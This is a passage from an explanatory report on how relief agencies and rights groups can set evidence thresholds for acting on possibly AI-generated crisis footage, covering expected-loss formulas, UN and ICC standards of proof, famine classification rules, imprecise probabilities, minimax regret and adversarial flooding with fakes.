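Emergency services seem to use much higher thresholds than the formula suggests. In *Situational Awareness Enhanced through Social Media Analytics* (2019), a survey of first responders, almost all of those interviewed said that they did not act on social media alone, because of policy or because they doubted its accuracy. Several instead sent staff to watch an affected area and respond if necessary, much as the coordinator might send two people ahead with a boat. Others verified reports of power cuts and then passed them to the electricity company.

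Huang and Billen (2020), in *Information Verification for Humanitarians*, reviewed the methods that aid organisations and newsrooms use and surveyed 20 crowdsourcing projects. They write that reports from the public are largely deemed unverifiable and therefore unsuitable for formal decisions. An agency that discards every unverified report is using a threshold close to 1, whatever the report concerns. When staff at Ushahidi, an online crisis-mapping platform, could not verify a report that seemed credible, they instead posted it with a note saying so, and readers could decide whether it was good enough for their purposes.

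*Evaluating the Impact of Incorporating Information from Social Media Streams* (Milburn and Wardell, 2012) models a fleet of relief vehicles with two lists of requests, one confirmed by assessment teams and one taken from social media. Drivers find out whether an unconfirmed request is accurate only when they arrive. In the extreme case where every unconfirmed request is false, a dispatcher who includes them reaches people with real needs no sooner, and usually later, than one who ignores them. In the opposite case, where every one is true, ignoring them leaves people waiting until someone finds them by slower means.

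Kirac and Milburn (2018) address the cases in between in *A general framework for assessing the value of social data*, which offers a way to judge whether to act on public reports before they are fully verified. They tried it on mobile deliveries in a case based on the 2010 Haiti earthquake, using real social media data. A related study, *Integrating uncertain user-generated demand data when locating facilities for disaster response*, compared three strategies for using unconfirmed reports to choose where to hand out supplies. Both are small computational demonstrations. They show that planners can calculate the trade-off, but they do not show that a real agency would have saved lives by acting sooner. Neither concerns AI-made video.

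The vehicle models also account for a delay that the village example leaves out. Sending the boat to one place makes it arrive later at the next, so *F* depends on who else is waiting. If a second village has confirmed flooding and needs the same boat, then at a probability of 0.5, the village in the video would have to be at least twice as badly off to get the boat first.

### Setting thresholds before the flood

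Disaster agencies have used these tools most fully in early warning. Under forecast-based financing, an agency decides in advance which forecast will trigger funding and which actions it will fund. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, 2015) develops a method for choosing those actions while accepting the risk of "acting in vain". Money spent preparing for floods that never come is acceptable if, over the years, preparing for the floods that do come saves more.

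Agreeing on a threshold in advance helps with incentives as well as arithmetic. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, by Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, explains that credible warnings too often lead to no action, because most money arrives after a disaster and managers have little reason to work through uncertain data beforehand. A relief agency could set a rule for footage too. If its managers agreed before the rainy season that a boat may leave at a probability of 0.36, the coordinator would not have to justify the trip alone if the village turned out to be dry. But if the rule were public, forgers would also know how convincing a video has to be.

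Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, in *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions*, warn that value-of-information calculations are accurate in real humanitarian situations only under certain conditions. They recommend that analysts calculate a forecast's value with the people who will act on it. An analyst in the capital may know how often a forecast is right, but a local volunteer is more likely to know whether the road is passable after a warning, and so whether acting early would help anyone.

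False alarms can also change how people respond to the next warning. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) examines this "cry wolf" effect by simulating a flood warning system over 1,000 years. It compares the total loss, which is flood damage plus the cost of preparing, with the loss without warnings. It reports hits and false alarms separately from the total loss because they measure forecast accuracy, while the loss depends on how people respond to the forecasts. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* also models users who lose trust after repeated false alarms, and finds that the value of a forecast is highly sensitive to assumptions about how losses compound.

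*F* should include lost trust. If the coordinator believes that a second wasted trip this month would make drivers refuse a third, she might raise *F* from 10 to 40. The expected loss would then be 20 for sending now and 9 for waiting, so she should wait. The studies do not give a figure for lost trust, so she has to estimate it from what she knows of her own drivers.

### What the formula leaves out

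No one can measure the losses in the worked example, so the coordinator has to decide how many wasted nights are as bad as one death, and whether a night's delay in another village counts the same as in this one. Writing the numbers down lets a colleague challenge them but does not make them objective. The comparison also uses averages. An agency that makes hundreds of these decisions can accept several trips in a row to dry villages, but a small charity with one boat and nervous donors may not survive them.

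Other data on a crisis can be as contested as a video. *Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises* (2025) describes two surveys of deaths in Darfur in 2004. One, supported by the World Health Organization, found mortality above the emergency threshold, and the other, supported by the World Food Programme, found it below. The results probably differed because the surveys covered different people over different periods. The article accepts that waiting for better data can have serious consequences "in terms of increased suffering and lives lost", but warns that experienced staff who decide quickly can be overconfident. In the coordinator's terms, a high *d* is a reason to act on a rough *p*, but it doesn't make *p* more accurate.

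The formula's largest simplification is that it treats the video as the only evidence. After three days of rain, the chance that the village is cut off might be 30% even if the video is fake. That would still be well above the coordinator's threshold of 0.09, so she should send the boat even if the video is proved fake, unless another village needs it more. Checking the file would then waste her time. She would learn more by phoning the next village, where a witness could tell her about the road directly.

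For the researchers, the other evidence weighs against acting. Even if the video is genuine, they would be unsure who the men are and why they are stopping people. The footage of the light over Gaza on the night of the Al-Ahli explosion was genuine, and many people still drew the wrong conclusion from it. If the researchers thought the accusation was 80% likely to be right, they would still be below their threshold of 87%.

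They could appeal to the army tonight to let aid through without accusing it of anything. If a mistaken appeal carried a loss of 5 points and the other figures stayed the same, the expected loss from appealing at a probability of 0.5 would be 2.5, compared with 3 from waiting.

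## Which standards of proof do organisations use?

The two thresholds for the village video, 36% for sending the team and 87% for accusing the army, were calculated from invented losses. Real organisations rarely write down a probability and instead use phrases such as "reasonable grounds to believe" or "verified". Each phrase sets a standard of proof, which is the strength of evidence an organisation requires before it states or does something. The researchers need to know what these phrases require because their file may end up with a UN commission or a prosecutor. The coordinator has fewer formal rules, although relief agencies have developed detailed ones for hunger and floods.

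### What UN investigators need

Most commissions of inquiry have adopted "reasonable grounds to believe" or "reasonable suspicion" as their standard of proof, according to OHCHR's *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), which draws on nearly 50 such bodies. A few have used a "balance of probabilities", meaning more likely than not. Commissions do not need the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction, because they do not decide guilt. OHCHR lets each commission choose its standard, partly because some can reach far more information than others, but expects it to explain the choice in its report.

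The commission on North Korea defined its standard more fully than most. It required a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give "a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person" reason to believe that something had happened. Commissions have applied similar wording to different kinds of claims. The 2004 commission on Darfur used reasonable suspicion to identify individuals who may have committed crimes, whereas a later UN exercise in the Democratic Republic of the Congo used it to decide whether incidents had occurred. In the village case, reasonable suspicion that a particular officer ordered the barrier would justify investigating him but would not establish that he gave the order.

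OHCHR's rules on corroboration may affect the quality of a finding more than the wording of its standard of proof. Investigators should try to confirm each piece of information with two other independent and reliable sources. One may be enough if the original source is reliable and has first-hand knowledge. An investigator who sees scars that match someone's account of torture, for example, can count that observation as corroboration. Sexual violence often has no witness other than the victim, so investigators compare the victim's account with what is known about the place, the alleged perpetrators and similar incidents.

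Ali, de La Bourdonnaye and colleagues (2020), in *Report on Digitally Derived Evidence Used in UN Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions*, studied how missions apply these rules to footage. All the missions they examined used the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard. Some treated an authenticated video as primary information, like an eyewitness interview, but still required corroboration from another primary source or from secondary information such as an NGO's report. Secondary information alone could never meet the standard. A commission could therefore make a finding from the authenticated village video and a credible report by a local group, but not from ten such reports without a first-hand source.

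Missions seldom explain how they authenticate a video. The 2019 commission on the Gaza protests took about 95% of its videos from social media, and one of its members said that at least three witness statements corroborated the videos. The commission also found that Israeli officials had relied on a misleadingly edited interview with a Palestinian medic who had been killed. She had described herself as a human shield for injured demonstrators, but the edit made it seem that she meant she was shielding Hamas.

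Investigators can use much weaker material to decide where to look. Murray, McDermott and Koenig (2022), in *Mapping the Use of Open Source Research in UN Human Rights Investigations*, interviewed people who had worked on these investigations, and the overwhelming majority valued open sources for generating leads. One experienced investigator said this had been the main use of open sources so far. The village video could serve as a lead even if it was probably fake, because a false lead wastes only some of the investigators' time.

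### What a criminal court needs

The International Criminal Court requires stronger evidence as a case advances. Under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, judges can issue an arrest warrant if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a person committed a crime. They need "substantial grounds to believe" it before they send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

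Judges decide separately whether to admit a video as evidence, based on its relevance, how much it could help to prove and whether using it would be unfair to the accused. They can admit a video and later give it hardly any weight, so admission does not settle whether the video is authentic. The prosecution must prove the facts that make up the crime beyond reasonable doubt, but it does not have to prove each piece of evidence to that standard. An imperfect video can therefore help to establish those facts alongside witnesses and documents.

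In 2017 the court issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relying partly on videos posted on social media that appeared to show him shooting prisoners or ordering their execution. He was killed in 2021 before standing trial, so no judge decided whether the videos would have supported a conviction.

Some international judges have expressed scepticism about open-source evidence, but Murray and colleagues found that this was mostly about NGO reports with anonymous original sources, rather than eyewitness videos. If the rights group wants its work to be useful in court, it should therefore hand over the village video and the record of how it obtained the footage, as well as its own report.

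Aksenova and Bergsmo (2015) link the growth of fact-finding commissions partly to the limits of criminal justice, which deals with individuals on specific charges. The commissions and the criminal justice system still exchange material. Becker (2025), in *Recent developments in reliance upon third-party fact-finding*, explains that the spread of fact-finding bodies gives states more opportunities to ask the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, to rely on these bodies' findings. A finding made on reasonable grounds does not become stronger when a state cites it there, and the judges must decide how much weight to give it.

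### What rights groups require of themselves

Rights groups set their own rules, which tend to list the evidence they need instead of naming a general standard. For example, CIR's "verified" label covers only the place and date, and Amnesty International would not publish on Mahbere Dego without both a location and testimony.

Such rules are easy to check, since a reader can see whether there was a witness. But a reader may take "verified" to mean more than the group intended, particularly if another group uses the word differently. CIR could truthfully call the village video verified without knowing who the men at the barrier were. The researchers would do better to label each claim separately, as Afghan Witness did with the Panjshir killings, where it was surer about some deaths than others.

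### How relief agencies grade evidence of famine

The most elaborate system for grading evidence in relief work is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), run by a partnership of UN agencies, governments and aid organisations. It places areas in one of five phases, from minimal food insecurity to famine. Analysts grade the evidence separately from the severity of the situation.

Under the IPC technical manual, analysts score each piece of evidence for its method and its timeliness, then count the pieces. A survey can count as good on method if it covers at least 25 clusters of households, and as limited if it covers at least five clusters and 90 observations. For timeliness, data from the current season count as good, and older data, usually from the past six months, count as limited. Evidence that is good on both measures is "reliable" (R2), evidence that is good on only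 one is "somewhat reliable" (R1+), and evidence that is limited on both gets the lowest usable score (R1−).

| Evidence level | Direct evidence on food consumption or livelihoods | Other evidence, at least R1− | What analysts can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, acceptable | One R1+ piece | Four pieces | The area's phase |
| 2, medium | One R2 piece or two R1 pieces | Five pieces | The phase and the number of people in each phase |
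| 3, high | Two R2 pieces | Six pieces | The phase and the number of people in each phase |

Analysts with thin evidence can still warn that an area is in crisis, but they cannot publish a count of the people affected. By the same reasoning, a match with the hills might let the coordinator report that the road is flooded, but she would need more evidence before reporting that 400 people were trapped. If organisations still disagree about an area after discussion, the IPC can record the minority view and pass it to decision-makers.

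Famine has stricter rules. At least 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) distinguishes famine with "solid evidence", where clear and compelling evidence supports all three criteria, from famine with "reasonable evidence", where analysts have clear evidence for two and good reason to think that the area has also met the third. FEWS NET (2024), an American early-warning service for famine, described a similar label, "Famine Likely", as a way to warn people when data are limited.

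These weaker labels make it possible to classify places that surveyors cannot enter. The food policy institute IFPRI reports that El Fasher and Kadugli, two Sudanese cities that had been under siege for months, were both in famine on reasonable evidence in autumn 2025. But even these labels require some data. In August 2025, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025), a panel of independent experts, confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate and judged conditions in neighbouring North Gaza to be similar or worse. It left North Gaza unclassified because it had too little evidence about the people there, and called for access so that agencies could make a full assessment. The *GRFC 2025 September Update* (2025), from a series of reports on food crises, says that analysts left out Rafah because it was largely depopulated.

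A party that keeps surveyors out can therefore keep an area off the list of famines, just as an army that cuts off the internet can stop videos from leaving a village. When there is no evidence from a place, an agency should ask who is blocking access before treating that as reassuring.

The committee's use of imperfect data also drew criticism. Humanitarian organisations had planned a representative survey of Gaza during the ceasefire of early 2025, but fighting resumed before they could do it. The committee instead used measurements of children's upper arms from health and feeding programmes, with a threshold of 15% rather than the usual 30%, which applies to weight for height. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) defends the decision. The committee concluded that the data were probably biased towards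 understating malnutrition, because many screenings counted only new cases. It had also used the same threshold in five reviews over two years, and four of them did not lead to a famine classification for malnutrition. This is good evidence that the committee did not choose the threshold to get the answer it wanted.

A famine classification does not oblige anyone to act. In NPR's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025), a World Food Programme spokesman said it "puts the world on notice". Governments can set their own threshold for acting, and some may wait for the label when they should have acted long before.

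### What happens when the data are ambiguous

*Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises* describes a case in Yemen that shows most clearly the danger of waiting for a famine label. In 2018–19, Save the Children warned that Yemen was on the brink of the "worst famine in 100 years", and the UN's top humanitarian official agreed. Médecins Sans Frontières objected that there were no good data to show that famine was imminent. Both sides could have been partly right, because large numbers of people can die of hunger without all three famine thresholds being met. In South Sudan, most of the excess deaths between 2014 and 2018 occurred in phases 3 and 4, so a donor who funded only phase 5 emergencies would have missed most of them.

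Health facilities in three regions of Ethiopia reported in 2023 that 66.4% of children were fully vaccinated by their first birthday. Researchers compared the electronic records with the clinics' registers and found that the electronic totals were 6–16% higher. Informants said that some staff had concentrated on vaccinating and neglected the records, and that others may have inflated the numbers. A planner who accepted the electronic figure might send too few vaccines.

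In Darfur, insecurity limited where the teams behind the two conflicting 2004 mortality surveys could work. The article plausibly argues that such confusion harms decisions, but it does not trace a bad decision to any of the three disputes. Politics also influenced what governments did about Darfur and Yemen, so better data might not have changed much.

Its advice to practitioners, which would also apply to a doubtful video, is to treat their first interpretation as a hypothesis, scrutinise data they agree with as closely as data they dislike, and not discard a surprising result too quickly.

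### No-regrets deployment and agreed triggers

Some agencies have decided in advance to accept false alarms. The World Health Organization has a "no regrets" policy of sending a predictable level of staff and money at the start of an emergency, without blaming the manager who sent them if less turns out to be needed. The reasoning is that an agency can call back surplus staff but cannot recover days lost by sending too few.

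A no-regrets policy reduces the blame for a false alarm, which can be the real reason a manager hesitates. But if an agency sends a boat to a false alarm, people in the next valley who need that boat still have to wait. The policy therefore works best for resources an agency can spare, such as two staff and a satellite phone.

Triggers agreed in advance, as in forecast-based financing, can also release money in stages. In July 2020, the UN's emergency fund released about $5 million for Bangladesh before floods on the Jamuna river peaked. A long-range forecast triggered preparations, and a shorter-range one triggered the distribution of aid. Agencies could therefore start the cheap work on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before doing the expensive work.

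A relief office could write a similar rule for footage. Nobody yet knows how often clips rated 50% likely to be real are real, so the rule would have to rely on things staff can observe. For example, the coordinator might send two people if heavy rain has fallen for three days, nobody in the village has answered the phone for 12 hours and the hills in one video match those around the village. She might send the full team once a second, independent source reports flooding. Her managers could check afterwards whether she had followed the rule.

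Forecasters accused of a false alarm have a defence that she would not have. The IPC Famine Review Committee argues that a famine projection should count as effective, not inaccurate, if it prompts action that prevents the famine. In Gaza, it observed a repeated cycle in which supplies generally rose after warnings and malnutrition improved slightly, until supplies fell again. This argument could excuse any failed forecast, so it is convincing only when there is evidence that the action took place, as there was in Gaza. Sending a boat cannot dry out a flooded village, so if the team finds dry land, the video was fake or misread.

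### Can an organisation check too much?

In July 2025, humanitarian practitioners and technologists at an IFRC workshop discussed how caution can cause harm. The workshop's published summary warns that "over-validation processes" delay communication and leave a vacuum that harmful content fills. It recommends that organisations reconsider how much risk they are willing to take, because staying silent also has dangers.

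The best argument for this view is that a late warning harms residents more than it harms the agency. Families by the river have to decide tonight whether to leave, and if the agency says nothing they will rely on rumours. If someone drowns because a warning was late, the agency may never learn of it, whereas a mistaken warning will bring complaints the next morning. Staff who want to avoid criticism will therefore tend to check for too long, even if they care about the people in danger.

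The opposing argument is that a mistake now can do harm in the next crisis. The same IFRC report explains that without trust, humanitarian organisations can lose access, their staff and volunteers face greater risks, and communities may miss vital support. Sam Gregory of WITNESS told an IFRC panel that when organisations like his make a mistake, "it's weaponized against us". If the rights group wrongly accuses the army tonight, accurate accounts from people it has never met may later be dismissed. A correction would not undo this. Amnesty International corrected its 1990 report on Kuwaiti incubators only after the report had been used to argue for war.

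Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what an organisation wants to say. The workshop focused mainly on giving people timely information, whereas a public mistake is most dangerous when an organisation assigns blame. An agency can quickly report that a road is probably under water and take longer to report who closed it. Public warnings remain difficult because they are urgent and a wrong one can make people ignore the next. For warnings, the case against long checks seems stronger, provided the agency says that the report is unconfirmed and when it will give an update.

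Neither side has measured its claim. The workshop summary gives no example of hours lost to over-validation or people harmed by it, and the evidence that one error closes off access comes largely from practitioners' experience. An agency could find out more by recording when it received each report, when it spoke publicly and whether it had to correct itself.

### Publishing before everything is settled

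Bellingcat published its findings on the Minneapolis shootings of January 2026 in stages, which is one way to release findings early. Eliot Higgins told CJR that one post synchronised several videos of Alex Pretti being disarmed and shot. People used it in arguments online, and it helped journalists who were questioning the White House.

Bellingcat could publish what it had established before settling every question about the shooting because there were several videos to compare and viewers could see for themselves how they fitted together. Some newsrooms had also published quickly after the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital, but their speed was less of a problem than their decision to lead with an official's claim about who was responsible.

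The rights group has only one video, so it could not copy the method exactly. It might publish the location on the first day, the date on the second and the unit's identity only after finding a witness. Each stage would need to stand on its own, since many readers would never see the later ones. The group should also consider whether publishing the location could endanger whoever filmed the barrier.

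Gregory advises organisations to be "transparent rather than certain" and disclose any remaining doubt, because a claim of certainty gives opponents more to use if it proves wrong. This advice is useful at every stage. As the Sri Lankan case showed, opponents may also quote published doubts, though disclosing them can help later.

A label can also lower the action threshold, worked out earlier as *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). For the full accusation, the threshold was 0.87. Suppose the researchers instead publish a statement that a video appears to show men in army uniform stopping civilians, and that they have not confirmed who the men are. If a mistake in this statement would lose 40 points instead of 200, and withholding it when it was true would lose 20 instead of 30, the threshold falls to 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. This requires the label to stay with the statement. Newspapers may shorten it to "army traps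 flood victims", and the loss from a mistake could then be almost as large as before.

### Converting standards into thresholds

A standard of proof implies a judgement about which mistake is worse, and the formula can make that judgement explicit. Only the balance of probabilities has a set numerical threshold. The other figures here are illustrative, and lawyers would dispute them.

| Standard | What it permits | Illustrative probability | What the figure implies |
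|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Further investigation | 0.05 | Ignoring a real event is 19 times as bad as a wasted inquiry |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | A commission's finding or an ICC arrest warrant | 0.4 | A miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false finding |
| Balance of probabilities | A finding by some commissions | Just over 0.5 | The two mistakes are about equally bad |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 0.95 | Convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one |
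| IPC evidence level 1 | Placing an area in a phase | None | The level reflects the amount and quality of evidence |
| Agreed trigger | Releasing money or staff | Set by the agency | The agency can choose the ratio openly |

In practice, corroboration rules probably take UN commissions well above the figure of 0.4, at which they would be accusing armies on weaker evidence than the rights group should accept. If investigators start at even odds and find two independent sources, each four times as likely to give its account if the incident happened as if it did not, the odds become 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The mission that investigated Israel's 2010 attack on a flotilla of aid ships for Gaza officially used the balance of probabilities, but its members wanted to feel "sure of their conclusions", which suggests a standard much stricter than 51%.

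An accusation also combines several claims, so showing that each one is more likely than not to be true may not be enough to support the whole. Suppose the researchers are 95% sure of the place and date, 85% sure that the men are soldiers and 75% sure that the soldiers have no good reason to stop people. If the three claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.61, far below the group's threshold of 0.87. The researchers should therefore assess the whole accusation they intend to publish as well as each claim in it.

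A commission normally applies the same standard throughout its report, however urgent each case is, whereas an action threshold changes with the potential losses. A fixed standard is inefficient in terms of those losses, but it stops investigators from accepting weaker evidence against a government they already distrust. The coordinator is deciding where to send a boat, not judging anyone, so she has less need of that protection and more reason to adjust her threshold to the weather.

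## What if no probability can be defended?

The thresholds for the village video help only someone who can estimate how likely the video is to be real. The coordinator used 0.5, but at midnight she may have no good answer if a colleague reasonably asks where that figure came from.

Nobody knows what share of the clips she receives are fake, and the figures vary even for clips that fact-checkers chose to examine. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI in 31% of 2,189 claims checked worldwide between January and 21 April, while the European network has reported monthly figures of 15% and 20%. Nobody has tested her detector on compressed flood videos either. If the share of fakes is between 10% and 60%, and the detector's accuracy is between 50% (no better than guessing) and 85%, then the chance that a flagged video is fake could be anything from 0.10 to 0.89.

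Several accounts may also come from a single source. Two people might each give an account that is four times as likely if the event happened as if it did not. Starting from even odds, the two accounts raise the probability of the event to 0.94 if they are independent, but only to 0.80 if one person was repeating the other. The threshold for accusing the army when waiting is impossible is 0.87, so the accounts meet it only if they are independent.

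Sometimes researchers can decide without knowing the exact probability. The researchers here were 95%, 85% and 75% sure of the three claims that make up their accusation, but they may not know how the claims depend on one another. They can still use a rule from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* to limit the chance that all three are true. It is at most 0.75, the smallest of the three probabilities, and at least 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.75 − 2, or 0.55. Every value in that range is below 0.87, so they should not publish the whole accusation.

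The economist Charles Manski calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude". In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he recommends that scientists report the range their evidence supports and choose policies without pretending to know more.

### Deciding with a range

Philosophers sometimes describe a range of probabilities as an imaginary committee. Each member holds one precise probability that fits the evidence, and the decision-maker asks what each member would do.

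If the coordinator can say only that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.8, sending the team now is still the best choice across that whole range, because it is best at any probability above 0.36. The researchers should wait at any probability below 0.97, so even a range from 0.2 to 0.95 is precise enough for them. In either case, arguing about the exact figure would waste time.

If the coordinator's range is 0.2 to 0.5, the committee splits, but it would still agree that checking is better than doing nothing. In this example, neither option loses any points if the video is fake. If it is real, checking loses 18 points and doing nothing loses 100. Decision theorists say that checking weakly dominates doing nothing, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. Manski (2008) argues in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* that when no probabilities are available,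 avoiding dominated options is the only rule everyone should accept.

Choosing between sending and waiting requires a further rule. Troffaes (2018) compares several in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. Under one of them, Γ-maximin, she would pick the option whose worst expected loss across the range is smallest. She could instead work out how much each option's expected loss exceeds that of the best option at each probability in the range, and pick the option whose largest excess is smallest.

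| Range 0.2 to 0.5 | Expected loss at 0.2 | Expected loss at 0.5 | Worst expected loss | Largest excess over the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send now | 8 | 5 | **8** | 4.4 |
| Wait six hours | 3.6 | 9 | 9 | **4** |

Γ-maximin narrowly favours sending, and the other rule narrowly favours waiting. Manski would call either choice reasonable but neither optimal. An agency could choose its rule before the rainy season, so that nobody chooses a rule to get the answer they already want.

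The range has to exclude some probabilities, or no check, however good, can change it. If the coordinator starts at 0.2 to 0.5 and a colleague matches the hills, which multiplies the odds by four, the range becomes 0.5 to 0.8. With five hours of checking left, the threshold for sending is 0.4, so the whole committee would now send. But if she says "it could be anything" and starts at 0 to 1, the range is still 0 to 1 after the match, because members who were certain stay certain.

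Ranges can also mislead people who make linked decisions one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin that may be biased to any degree. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might reasonably refuse each bet on its own, but anyone who refuses both gives up a guaranteed gain of 5. An office should consider its decisions about a video together.

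### Minimax regret

If the coordinator can't defend even a range of probabilities, she could use minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1951. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been, given what was really happening. She finds the largest regret each option could produce and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The invented losses for the village were already measured this way, so she can use them as the regrets.

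| | Regret if the video is real | Regret if it is fake | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team:** send now | 0 | 10 | **10** |
| Team: wait six hours | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Team: do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **Accusation:** accuse now | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Accusation: wait six hours | 6 | 0 | **6** |
| Accusation: do nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The coordinator should send the team and the researchers should wait, as they should at a probability of 0.5.

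Minimax regret differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer minimax regret. If one scenario is terrible whatever anyone does, a tiny improvement in that scenario decides the choice under maximin. Suppose the suffering behind the barrier adds a loss of 300 points if the video is real, whatever the researchers do. Accusing now would then have a worst outcome of 300 and waiting a worst outcome of 306. Under maximin the researchers would accuse now, risking a loss of 200 if the accusation is false, to reduce the worst outcome by 6 points. Adding the 300 points does not change their regrets, because it is the same for every option.

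Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random costs between 0 and 1, with three options and two equally likely scenarios. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the worst regret gave 0.329. The improvement is small, and problems with random costs may not resemble a flood.

### Objections and replies

The best-known objection is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose a neighbouring district offers to borrow the boat for the week. If the video is fake, lending the boat would do 9 points more good than keeping it, but if the video is real, lending it would lose 60. The best possible result with a fake video is now 9 points better, so the regret of a wasted trip rises from 10 to 19. The worst regret is 18 for waiting and 60 for lending. The coordinator should therefore wait, even though she should have sent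 the team before the offer and will not lend the boat. If she could put the probability that the video is real at 0.5, her expected losses would be 5 from sending and 9 from waiting, with or without the offer.

The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954 and thought it very serious. Manski replies that Chernoff never showed that minimax regret leads to worse results. He thinks a decision maker should do well with the options they have, and need not be consistent across sets of options they might have had. The coordinator may also learn from the district's offer how much good the boat could do elsewhere.

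This reply works less well if somebody can add options on purpose. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option with the lowest cost in at least one scenario can be made the minimax-regret choice if someone adds another option with suitable costs. They worry that firms competing for public projects could do this. In a relief office, a manager who wanted to keep the boat at home could suggest lending it. The suggestion would have to be best in some scenario, because otherwise it could not change the choice between the existing options. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a condition of this kind to characterise a version of the rule. An office can protect itself further by fixing its list of options before anyone calculates regrets.

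Minimax regret can also lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when they compare the options two at a time. Manski does not find this cycle troubling in a single decision. The coordinator can avoid it by comparing all her options at once.

The objection that matters most for footage is that the decision can depend on which scenarios are listed. Suppose a colleague points out that the video might be bait for an ambush, with a loss of 150 if the team goes. The worst regret of sending is now 150, so minimizing the worst regret means waiting, however unlikely the ambush is. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

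As a compromise, they suggest setting limits on the probabilities without choosing exact values. If the coordinator can defend saying that an ambush is at most 5% likely, her worst expected regret from sending is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 150, or 17. That is below the 18 from waiting, so she should send. If the lowest limit she can defend is 6%, the figure rises to 18.4 and she should wait. She can decide without knowing how likely the video is to be real, but she needs a limit on the risk of an ambush, which her security staff are better able to judge.

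### When the other side adapts

An army or militia that wants to discredit footage can make checks less reliable by changing what else is in circulation. So far, this report has ignored that possibility and treated the video as uncertain in the way tomorrow's weather is.

In the detector example, a cleared clip was 98% likely to be real when 10% of clips were fake, but 79% likely when 60% were, even though the clip and the detector were the same. If the researchers cannot wait, perhaps because the army is about to clear the site, the extra fakes push the clip below their threshold of 87%. With 900 genuine clips in circulation, the opponent would have to increase the number of fakes from 100 to about 765 to bring the probability down to that threshold. That is not many for someone with a video generator, and the fakes would not have to fool anybody.

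The flood of fakes affects the coordinator less, because the chance that a cleared clip is real is still far above her threshold of 0.36. But if the detector wrongly flags a genuine clip, the chance that it is real falls from 0.61 to about 0.11, and she would switch from sending to waiting.

Flooding also takes up analysts' time. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* describes a pro-Russian campaign that used emails and social media mentions to ask more than 800 organisations to verify fabricated graffiti, videos and screenshots. It aimed to divert journalists' resources, or to get fact-checkers to spread the claims by debunking them. If such a campaign lengthened the coordinator's check from six hours to 12, waiting would do more harm, so the threshold for sending now would fall from 0.36 to 0.22. However, she would also have reason to trust the video less.

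A single altered picture can sometimes have the same effect. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, an AI-enhanced image based on real footage circulated widely, and people used it to discredit the authentic videos. WITNESS reports that Sam Gregory commented, "you just need to cast doubt."

The Sudanese journalist Yosra Sabir accused the RSF of deliberately flooding platforms with fake footage of El Fasher, although there is little evidence that the RSF made the fakes itself. She also told Arab News that most of the footage from the first two days was authentic. If early footage is usually more reliable, clips that an archive saved and time-stamped before the fakes spread deserve more trust than similar clips that surface later. However, a group planning an attack could start posting fakes beforehand.

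Bait works in the opposite direction. Suppose forgers know that the coordinator sends a boat whenever the probability is above 0.36, and that she receives ten genuine appeals of a certain kind each month. They could add almost 18 equally convincing fakes before the probability for such an appeal fell to 0.36. Near that limit, she would still be right to answer every appeal, but her team would make nearly two wasted trips for each useful one. If the forgers mean to attack the team, so that a false alarm loses 150 points instead of 10, her threshold for leaving before the check is finished rises to 0.89. The risk of ambush can therefore make a relief agency as cautious as a rights group.

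### What an organisation can do about it

The most useful defence is evidence from a source that the opponent is not flooding with fakes. One independent witness whose account is four times as likely if the event happened than if it did not would raise the cleared clip's probability from 79% to 94%, even with the extra fakes. Robert Trafford told CJR that Forensic Architecture now uses far more witness interviews, anchored in traditional open-source methods. Krishna Karra of Bloomberg News treats satellite images as a long series of data instead of relying on one striking picture. For the village, river gauge readings or years of earlier images of the valley would also provide independent evidence, provided the researchers obtain them directly.

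A witness is easiest to trust if somebody in the organisation knew them before the crisis. A familiar voice on the phone is better evidence than a stranger's, but voices can be cloned, so the caller should also be able to answer a question that only that person could. Relying on a few contacts, however, puts them in danger and leaves the organisation without information if it loses them. Four people who had quietly helped the news agency AFP document the war from El Fasher, two of them doctors, had died by 10 November 2025, according to Arab News. An organisation should have several contacts who do not depend on one another, and should let them stop at any time.

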